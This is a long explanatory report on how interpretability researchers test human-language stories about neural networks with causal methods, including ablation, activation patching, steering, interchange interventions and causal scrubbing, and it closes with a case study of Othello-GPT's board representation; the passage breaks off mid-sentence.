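# Testing functional stories about neural networks against causal evidence

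## What do stories about neural networks claim?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the shape of the chain, but a training procedure sets most of the numbers in it, called weights, by adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a very large collection of examples. Anyone with a copy of the resulting program can inspect it in full, although nobody wrote it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how such programs produce their behaviour. Its findings tend to reach people outside the field as short descriptions in everyday language, such as "this network keeps a map of the game board" or "this network plans ahead".

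Such a description is a functional story, meaning a claim, in terms a person finds natural, about what a network or one of its parts does. People need these stories because a list of several billion weights explains nothing to them. The stories are also easy to produce. The most direct check is a causal test, in which researchers change the network's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes as the story predicts. But a check requires a definite claim, and most stories combine several claims.

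### Inside a transformer

As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Unlike the network's weights, activations vary with the input. The network computes them in stages, called layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes all the positions in the text side by side. At each position there is a running list of numbers, the residual stream. It starts as a stand-in for the token at that position, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum:

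$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial list, $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and the two terms in the bracket are what the two halves of layer $k$ added. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can consider each component's contribution separately and ask what it was for.

The first half of each layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. For a given position, a head computes a weight for each position it can draw on, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The second half is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Each of its units, called an MLP neuron, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes the sum through a non-linear function, and uses the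 result to scale a fixed list of numbers, which it adds back to the stream. Some authors use "neuron" more loosely, for any single number in a layer's output, which matters later in this report.

To find out what the activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier that learns to predict a chosen property of the input from the activations at one place in the network. The property might be whether a word is a noun or whether a sentence is positive. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the property is decodable there. This conclusion needs a control, because a powerful enough classifier can learn to fit almost anything. Hewitt and Liang introduced the usual control in 2019. Researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Barez and colleagues also point out that a decodable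 property may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer.

### What a story commits its teller to

A network trained only on lists of moves from a board game can learn to continue them with legal moves. One story about such a network is that it has a world model, meaning that its activations record which pieces stand where and it derives the legal moves from that record. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on the game Othello. Similarly, a chess network may pick a strong move without an attached search program. One story is that it plans, meaning that it represents the moves likely to follow and uses them to choose its current move. For image networks, the classic story is a hierarchy. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the parts of such a network respond to and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns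 in the deeper ones. The natural interpretation is that the network builds the complex patterns from the simple ones.

All of these describe how a person might do the job, which is a large part of their appeal. Each can also assert any of four things, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The information is present. Somebody with access to the activations could read the board, the future move or the edge off them.
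2. It is used. If the information were different, the output would be different too.
3. It is computed in the way described. The network gets from input to output by the steps in the story, and not by some other route that happens to leave the same traces.
4. This explains the behaviour over a stated range of inputs: all legal games, say, or only openings from tournament play.

A network could contain a record of the board without using it. It could also use the record but compute it in a way no player would recognise. Or the whole account could hold in the opening but fail in the endgame.

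Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example of how easily one claim turns into a stronger one. Suppose a researcher collects many prompts, notes which ones a chat model refuses, and trains a probe that accurately predicts refusal from the activations at a middle layer. This shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but people are tempted to write that the model "represents refusal" there, or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might instead have detected something else, such as the mention of a weapon, that affects the middle layer's activations and triggers the refusal by a separate path. The probe would then be just as accurate, even though the middle layer played no part in the decision.

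The researcher then overwrites the activations at that layer, and the refusal rate changes. This is evidence that the model uses those activations, at least for the prompts and the kind of overwriting in the experiment. It does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways might produce refusals equally well and the overwriting might have altered several concepts at once. It also does not show what will happen with an untested kind of jailbreak (a prompt built to get round the refusal).

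Joshi and colleagues describe these steps with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, the next is intervention, and the highest is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The rungs do not match the four claims exactly. Probing is on the lowest rung and supports presence. Ablation and patching, which remove or replace activations, are on the middle rung and support use. The other two claims need evidence against rival explanations and tests on new kinds of input, which a higher rung does not supply by itself.

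In a pilot on 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each method with the rung that the claim's wording suggests. Of 185 claims, 53.5% were worded more strongly than the method supports. Most were one rung too high, typically because the paper reported a patching result as "the circuit" for a task. Another 12.4% were two rungs too high, using a verb such as "encodes" or "represents" for a result from a purely observational method.

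That figure is less certain than it looks. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main labelling under human oversight, and when the same model repeated the labelling with a single fixed prompt, the rate was 41.9%. The rate also depends heavily on what "encodes" means. The pilot's codebook places the word on the top rung, while the same paper's checklist for practitioners lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association only. This looks like an oversight, but it shows how hard the word is to pin down, since specialists who had set out to do so used it in both senses. The authors warn against taking the result as evidence that the findings are unreliable. It measures what a reader could wrongly conclude, and one of the overstated papers in their sample reports results that several groups have replicated.

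### The Donkey Kong transistor

Barez and colleagues complain that researchers more often show that an explanation is understandable than that it matches the mechanism. Two studies from before the current wave of work give reasons not to trust a story just because it fits the observations, uses familiar concepts and comes from people who know the system.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this processor, and the Atari game console of the late 1970s used a nearly identical one. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running real games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulation as a brain and three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space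 Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as its behaviours. They wanted to see whether the methods would lead towards the engineers' description of the chip, which consists of registers and an arithmetic unit, with adders inside that unit and logic gates inside the adders.

One method was the lesion study. They forced each transistor in turn into the "on" state and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, for 1,560 no game started, and for 186 exactly one game failed. Those 186 transistors implement small general-purpose functions, such as parts of an adder, that one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not. It would therefore be wrong to call one of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor, although similar results in a brain invite talk of a region for faces or for fear.

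This was a causal experiment with perfect access and no noise, and the obvious story was still false. The lesions showed that *Donkey Kong* uses that transistor, in the sense that the game would not start with it stuck. The mistake is to infer that the transistor is therefore for *Donkey Kong*. With only three programs to compare, the data gave no evidence against that inference, and Jonas and Kording think the pattern is unlikely to carry over to other games.

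Purely observational methods did worse. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, as a physiologist might plot a cell's firing against the brightness of a light. A few transistors were strongly tuned to certain brightness levels. None of the five they display has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness, and the correlation probably came from differences between stages of the game. Another analysis, which reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying signals, did recover the chip's clock and the line that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those findings are correct but explain very little about how the chip processes information.

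*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* acknowledges that the comparison between a brain and a processor has limits. A trained network also differs from a processor, because a small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas training produces something with no blueprint to recover. The paper adds that the lesions would have meant much more if the experimenters could have controlled the chip's code so that it repeated a single operation. Researchers who study neural networks do have that control, since they can choose any input. I would therefore not take the study as proof that lesions teach nothing.

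The study is therefore weak evidence against using lesions in general, but much stronger evidence against inferring a part's purpose from a list of what breaks without it.

### One neuron, three meanings

In the second study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used a method that is still in use today: find the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and look for what they have in common. They applied this method to BERT, a transformer language network that Google released in 2018. They fed BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took BERT's final-layer output at a special marker that opens the text. This output is a list of 768 numbers that people commonly use as a summary of the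 sentence. They call each of these numbers a "neuron", which is different from an MLP neuron.

Neuron 221 looked easy to interpret on the Quora questions, where the sentences that activated it most asked what particular songs meant. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences stated historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. The network was the same in all three cases, but anyone who looked at only one collection would have come away confident in a story about the neuron, and that story would have depended on the collection.

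To see how general this was, the team gave annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether they were top examples or random draws. Two people judged each set. Both found a shared pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, against 14% of the random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. As a further control, the team ranked sentences along randomly chosen directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 82% of those sets, so these directions were as easy to interpret as neurons, even though nobody had any reason to think them meaningful.

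Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, distinct enough that a simple classifier can identify a sentence's collection from its 768 numbers. Within one region, the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be close together, and therefore similar, whatever the direction represents. The annotators also contributed, since some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

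Some of BERT's directions do have stable meanings, but far fewer than any one dataset suggests. The team also checked whether the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily along each neuron. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections at once for 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent. Of the four claims, the one about range failed, because a real pattern in the Quora questions was treated as true of the neuron in general. The experiment could not have shown use, because it changed no activations.

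The result became one of the standard arguments against trying to understand networks neuron by neuron. Another was that some neurons respond to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to units that a second, specially trained model extracts from the activations. That consensus no longer holds. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a basis as the extracted units, meaning that a comparably small number of them carries the computation. Cammarata went further in October 2026, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic evidence for tangled neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026)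 followed with technical support for this view.

How far this goes is still in dispute. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Within a model family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grows about twentyfold, so a sparse description can still be very long.

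The newer work changes the question from what makes a neuron fire to what the neuron contributes when it fires. It does not refute Bolukbasi and colleagues, who studied a different kind of unit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that an MLP neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their examples, a neuron in Meta's open model Llama 3.1, pushes the output towards the name "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John.

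## How does a causal test of such a claim work?

To find out what an activation contributes, researchers run the network on an input, overwrite the activation partway through, and run the later layers on the new value. If the output changes, the activation mattered on that input. The methods in this section all use this procedure but differ mainly in the replacement value, which largely determines which of the four claims a result can support.

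Researchers also need a number for how much the output changed. Barez and colleagues define the effect of intervening on a set of components $S$, for an input $x$, as the drop in some score $M$ of the network's output:

$$s(S,x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\tilde h_S$ stands for the replacement activations. One useful score is the log-odds of the expected output. If the network normally gives that output probability $p$, and gives it $\tilde p$ after the intervention, the change in log-odds is

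$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$$

In natural log-odds, a fall from 90% to 50% is a change of 2.2, and a fall from 99% to 90% is a change of 2.4. The odds shrink by a factor of about ten in both cases, but the second fall looks minor in raw probabilities. When a language model chooses between two words, researchers often compare the words' logits, the raw scores the network converts into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

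### Ablation

In zero ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero. In mean ablation, they set it to its average over a dataset, and in resampling ablation, to its value on another, randomly chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning for a network. If a component's output normally lies between 40 and 60, setting it to zero removes information but also gives the later layers a value they never received in training.

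Mean ablation has a less obvious problem. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argue that people who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output carries no information the task needs, not that the network would work just as well with that output held constant, which is what mean ablation tests. Resampling tests the first meaning, since the component's output keeps its usual range and spread but is unrelated to the current input.

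Their example is a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. Such a network might normally rely on module 2 and use module 3 only when module 2 is off. If module 2's average output is zero, mean ablation has the same effect on the rest of the network as dropping module 2. Module 3 takes over, so module 2 appears to have done nothing. Resampling instead replaces module 2's output with plausible but wrong values, and performance falls.

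Ablation can support the second claim, that the network uses a component. Chan and colleagues note that ablation is suited to showing which components matter for a behaviour, but not what information each one processes. For example, removing the *Donkey Kong* transistor showed that the game needed it, but not what the transistor computed.

### Activation patching

Activation patching narrows the question to one piece of information. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The activations on this prompt reflect that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a fact about a location. An ablation disturbs all of this at once. In patching, the researcher picks a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", and proceeds as follows:

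1. Run the network on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
3. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the normal runs.
4. Repeat for every activation of interest, for example the MLP output at each layer.

If the patch moves the answer towards "Paris", the activation carries information about the landmark, and the network uses it. With an Italian prompt about the Colosseum, the test would instead locate where the network processes language.

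The direction of the patch matters. Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and the altered prompt corrupted. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and shows which of them the network needs to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run and shows which are enough to restore it. A standard score for denoising is the share of the difference that the patch recovers:

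$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit for "Rome" is 4 higher than the logit for "Paris" on the clean prompt and 4 lower on the corrupted one. A patch that raises the difference from −4 to +2 recovers 6 of the 8 units, or 75%. Barez and colleagues warn that the recovered fraction can fall below 0 or rise well above 1, especially when the clean and corrupted logit differences are close together.

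Noising and denoising can give different lists of components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that receives signals from A and B. If C works only when both signals are right, noising either A or B breaks the output, so noising finds all three components. Denoising only A or only B doesn't restore the output, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C works when at least one signal is right, denoising finds all three, while noising finds only C, because when only A or only B is noised, the other signal is still right.

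Real transformers contain such backups. When researchers disable an attention head that copies a name to the output, other heads may start copying it instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The original head still shows up in the results, but it looks much less important than it is.

Their toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows another way a test can mislead. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already includes the head's contribution. Someone who ran only this test might conclude that the head plays no part. Path patching avoids this problem by letting a patch reach a single target component instead of everything downstream. It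 can also show whether component A affects the output through component B, or affects it directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal.

Patching supports the claim of use more precisely than ablation, since it ties the effect to a specified difference between two prompts. Path patching also gives some evidence for the third claim, about how the network computes its answer. But patching doesn't test how the network handles what the prompts have in common. If both prompts are questions about which country a person leads, one naming Angela Merkel and the other Joe Biden, patching will find components that handle the person and miss any that encode that the answer must be a country. The result also doesn't extend to other kinds of prompt.

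Researchers without a suitable pair of prompts have to use ablation instead. Reward models score answers so that other models can learn from the scores, and their data already pair an answer that people preferred with one they rejected. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) patches between these two answers, using noising by default.

### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

After finding the components that matter, researchers often propose that a subset of them, a circuit, carries out the task. Barez and colleagues score such a proposal by replacing first the circuit and then everything else. With $\bar S$ for the components outside the circuit $S$, and averages taken over inputs $x$ that call for the behaviour,

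$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[M\big(f(x)\big)\right]}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[M\big(f(x_{[\bar S\leftarrow \tilde h_{\bar S}]})\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[M\big(f(x)\big)\right]}$$

Suppose a network is right 90% of the time when whole, 30% without the circuit, and 72% with only the circuit intact. Necessity is then 0.67 and sufficiency is 0.8. (These formulas work poorly for log-odds, which can be zero or negative.) Both scores need to be compared with the scores of random sets of components of the same size, because replacing most of a network usually harms performance whichever parts are replaced.

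This kind of sufficiency is stricter than the kind denoising shows. The "Prize" neuron passes the denoising test because the experimenter gives it a clean activation. It would fail if tested as a circuit on its own, because the head that supplies "Nobel" would be corrupted.

The whole network is necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so a circuit is informative only if it leaves out much of the network. A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, most circuit papers do not claim minimality and test only whether the circuit is sufficient. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* introduced statistical tests for preserved behaviour, localisation and minimality, and applied them to six published circuits. In two of these, removing a fifth of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model. According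 to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

Even perfect scores for a circuit only show where in the network the computation happens, because the scores would be the same under any explanation of what each part does.

### Steering

In steering, researchers add something to an activation and leave the rest of it in place:

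$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is a direction in the space of activations, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it is applied. A simple way to get $v$ is to average the activations over prompts that show some property, such as politeness, and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. If the story about $v$ is right, adding it should make the output more polite, and subtracting it should make the output less polite. Barez and colleagues recommend checking that the effect holds across different strengths and paraphrases, and looking for side effects on other behaviour.

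A related method changes the strength of whole components. *Failure by Interference* examined why language models make mistakes when balancing brackets, and found that some components reliably promoted the right token and others added noise. Strengthening the reliable components substantially improved performance.

Successful steering supports a weak form of the second claim, that the later layers respond to this direction in the predicted way. It does not show that the network ever uses the direction when it is not being steered, and a large $\alpha$ can produce activations that no ordinary input would.

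### Interchange interventions

Unlike the methods so far, interchange interventions require a full account of what the network computes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) write the story as a small program, called a causal model, and perform the same operation on the program and the network. Their example is a network that adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$. According to the story, the network first computes $x+y$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $z$.

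The operation needs two inputs, a base and a source. Here the base is $(1, 2, 3)$, for which the network outputs 6, and the source is $(4, 5, 7)$. We run the network on the source and save the activation at $L$, then run it on the base with the saved activation at $L$. If $L$ holds $x+y$, its value is now $4+5=9$, the network adds the base's $z$, and the output is $9+3=12$. If $L$ holds $y+z$, its value is now $5+7=12$, and adding the base's $x$ gives 13. If the network doesn't use $L$, the output is still 6.

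With $(4, 5, 6)$ as the source, this test fails to separate the first two stories. If $L$ holds $x+y$, the output is $9+3=12$, and if it holds $y+z$, the output is $11+1=12$. Each digit of this source is 3 more than the corresponding digit of the base, so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. The source $(4, 5, 7)$ separates $x+y$ from $y+z$, but it cannot separate $y+z$ from $x+z$, because both give 13. A source of $(2, 4, 7)$ exceeds the base by 1, 2 and 4, and no two selections from those numbers have the same sum. Every possibility therefore gives a different output:

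| What $L$ contributes | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| $y$ | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| $z$ | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| $x+y$ | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| $x+z$ | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| $y+z$ | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| $x+y+z$ | 15 | 16 | 13 |

The choice of inputs thus decides what a test can rule out. Geiger and colleagues themselves use $(4, 5, 6)$ to illustrate the procedure, which does no harm, because their criterion covers every pair of inputs. Write $C^{V\leftarrow a'}(a)$ for the program's output on base $a$ when its intermediate variable $V$ takes the value from source $a'$, and $N^{L\leftarrow a'}(a)$ for the network's output after the matching swap. The story passes if

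$$C^{V\leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L\leftarrow a'}(a) \quad \text{for all } a, a'$$

Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs and so a million pairs. If the equality holds for all of them, and for a matching test of the location that holds $z$, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. Every intervention on the program then has a counterpart in the network with the same result. Later definitions, such as the one in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), also allow several source inputs at once. For example, taking $x+y$ from $(4, 5, 7)$ and $z$ from $(0, 0, 8)$ should give 17, whatever the base input is.

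Real networks seldom match perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of $n$ sampled pairs on which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\,C^{V\leftarrow a'_i}(a_i) = N^{L\leftarrow a'_i}(a_i)\,\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the equality holds and 0 otherwise. A false story still scores above zero. If $L$ holds $x+y$ and someone proposes $y+z$, the two predictions are the same whenever $x$ and $z$ change by the same amount, which happens for 6.7% of random pairs. On a task with two or three possible answers, a false story will match the result by chance far more often.

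The score also depends on how researchers choose the interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score as an average over stated populations of inputs and interventions, so changing either population changes the claim. For example, swapping each variable with probability 0.5 is a much more severe disturbance than swapping with probability 0.1. The average also needs a margin of error. Asiaee uses a standard bound, under which 738 random tests are enough to estimate the accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, provided the researcher fixes that number in advance instead of stopping when the result looks good.

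A high IIA supports the first two claims together because, unlike a probe, the test picks out only information that the rest of the network uses. It also supports the third claim, but only at the program's level of detail. If $L$ held $x$ and $y$ as two separate numbers and a later layer added them, every swap would give the same output as if $L$ held their sum. For the fourth claim, a test on sampled inputs covers only the population they came from.

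Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a more realistic task, deciding whether one sentence, such as "every baker eats no bread", implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared a network built on BERT, which got 88% of test examples right, with an older recurrent network, which got 46%. They wrote simplified versions of a known logical procedure for the task and searched both networks for locations that matched its intermediate steps. The BERT network partly realised the procedure's causal structure, and the recurrent network did not.

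The search is a weak point because researchers who test the wrong locations can miss structure that is there, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges. A variable may also be spread over many neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *Causal Abstraction*, a general theory of the method, by translating the activations into new coordinates before the swap.

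### Causal scrubbing

An interchange test usually changes one or a few variables and checks whether the output changes as predicted. A story about a network implies that some differences between inputs do not matter at a given component, so replacements that scramble only those differences should leave the behaviour intact. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced, makes all of these replacements in the same run.

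Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The proposed story is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and component C and the third number are irrelevant. On the input $(5, 6, 7)$, the experimenter may replace A's activation with the one from $(8, 0, 4)$, because 8 is also greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input.

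The algorithm starts from the output and works backwards. For each component in the story, it draws a random input on which the component supposedly computes the same value as on the original input, then repeats this for the components that feed into it. Components outside the story get activations from an unrelated random input. A single run can therefore combine activations from dozens of inputs.

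The experimenter then compares the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, before and after scrubbing. The share of loss recovered is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did no harm on average, and 0% means that the scrubbed network does no better than its own answers matched to the wrong inputs.

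Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a shorter account of the same work, tests a story about a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The basic story is that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The team then added details about how the heads get this information. The story recovered 88% of the loss with details for the first two heads, 84% with details for the third, and 72% with both sets.

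Those percentages make the explanation look better than it is, because the random baseline is so poor. The 72% corresponds to a loss of 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the intact network. A program that ignored its input and always gave the same probability would have a lower loss, 0.573. The team later conceded that they should have included this comparison. They still found the explanation meaningful, because the network makes very confident predictions and each wrong one adds a lot to the loss.

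Scrubbing can test the third claim rigorously. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a trial on a program that adds four digits in a known order. The experimenters wrote 24 stories, one for each order in which the program might have taken the digits. The correct story had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. Swapping the two digits that the program adds first correctly left the loss unchanged, and the more steps a story got wrong, the higher its loss. But a story that specifies only that a part sorts a list will pass whichever sorting method the network uses, and some false stories also pass, for reasons explained later in this report.

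The method is also limited to its dataset. To test a story about a rare property, the experimenter needs other inputs that share the property, and the dataset may contain none. So scrubbing supports the fourth claim only for kinds of input that have varied examples in the dataset.

Barez and colleagues still list causal scrubbing, along with interchange interventions, as a popular way to validate a circuit. But Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later wrote that few people had built on it, partly because it is annoying to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad. He thinks the explanations are in fact bad. His team gave up interpretability research partly because of the method's results, including a poor score for the simplest account of induction heads.

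## Does Othello-GPT represent the board and use it?

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square and traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. A player with no legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. Because one move can flip discs on the far side of the board, working out who owns each square from a list of moves takes some work.

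*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on such lists. The network has eight layers, and its residual stream holds 512 numbers at each position. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. It was trained to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The data included no description of the board, the disc colours or the rules.

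On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised the games, Li and colleagues picked one of Othello's four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of the game tree), and trained the network again. The rate of illegal moves was still only 0.02%. This rules out memorised move sequences, but the network may have seen some of the test positions in training, because different sequences can lead to the same position.

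### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They began with linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each answer and choose the answer with the largest sum. These were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% for linear probes on a network with random weights. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares after the seventh layer.

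Training evidently made the board much easier to read from the activations. A nonlinear probe could in principle work out the board on its own from traces of the moves, but it would then have done well on the random network too, which also preserves some information about the moves. Its error rate there stayed at about 26%.

### Editing the board

That supports only the first of the four claims, that the information is present. To test use, the team changed one square of the board that the probe read from the activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Write $x$ for the activations at the latest position, $p_\theta$ for the probe, and $B'$ for the board with one disc's colour changed. The edit repeatedly applies

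$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(x), B'\big)}{\partial x}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from $B'$ and $\alpha$ sets the step size. This is gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, but it adjusts the activations and leaves all the weights alone. The best results came from editing the output of layer 4, running the next layer, editing again, and so on to the last layer.

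The team had to repeat the edit at later layers because the network tends to undo a single edit. In one example, the team flipped a disc at one layer, and it was back to its old colour at the next. The edit changes only the latest position in the sequence, so attention heads can still bring in information about the real game from earlier positions.

For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, the score counts the illegal moves among the network's top $N$ predictions plus the legal moves missing from them. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. Each illegal move in the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at most 6% of the 1,000 test cases contained any. On a second set of 1,000 cases, which used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the training data cannot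 have contained any game that led to those boards.

The team also edited each square in turn to see which ones affected the probability of a given move. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those whose discs made the move legal. For a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. That fits with experts choosing moves for strategic reasons, but this network was also worse in general. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misread 9.4% of squares.

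### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels, although the failure had suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated way. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe on the same network then read up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% with the black and white labels.

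The labels matter because a linear probe cannot determine whether a disc is black or white from whether it belongs to the player to move and whose turn it is. Let $u$ be $+1$ for a disc of the player to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and let $t$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. The disc is black exactly when $ut = 1$. Suppose a linear probe had a score $au + bt + k$ that was positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require $a+b+k>0$ and $-a-b+k>0$, which together give $k>0$. The two white cases give $k<0$ in the same way, so no such probe exists. A nonlinear probe can compute the product $ut$, which is probably how the original nonlinear probe succeeded. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised those and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time, which is consistent with the linear probe's 75% accuracy.

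In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural variables for the network, because it predicts moves for both sides and the rules are the same for each, although a person watching the game would naturally track black and white. Nanda and colleagues warn of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", which can lead to false negatives as well as false positives. Here, anyone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that the network had no usable record of who owned the discs.

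The new labels also made the edits much simpler. Instead of gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector at each layer: the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square. This matters because gradient descent has a lot of freedom, and might find a change that satisfies the probe but affects the output for some unrelated reason. A fixed direction has much less room for that. The simple edits worked at least as well:

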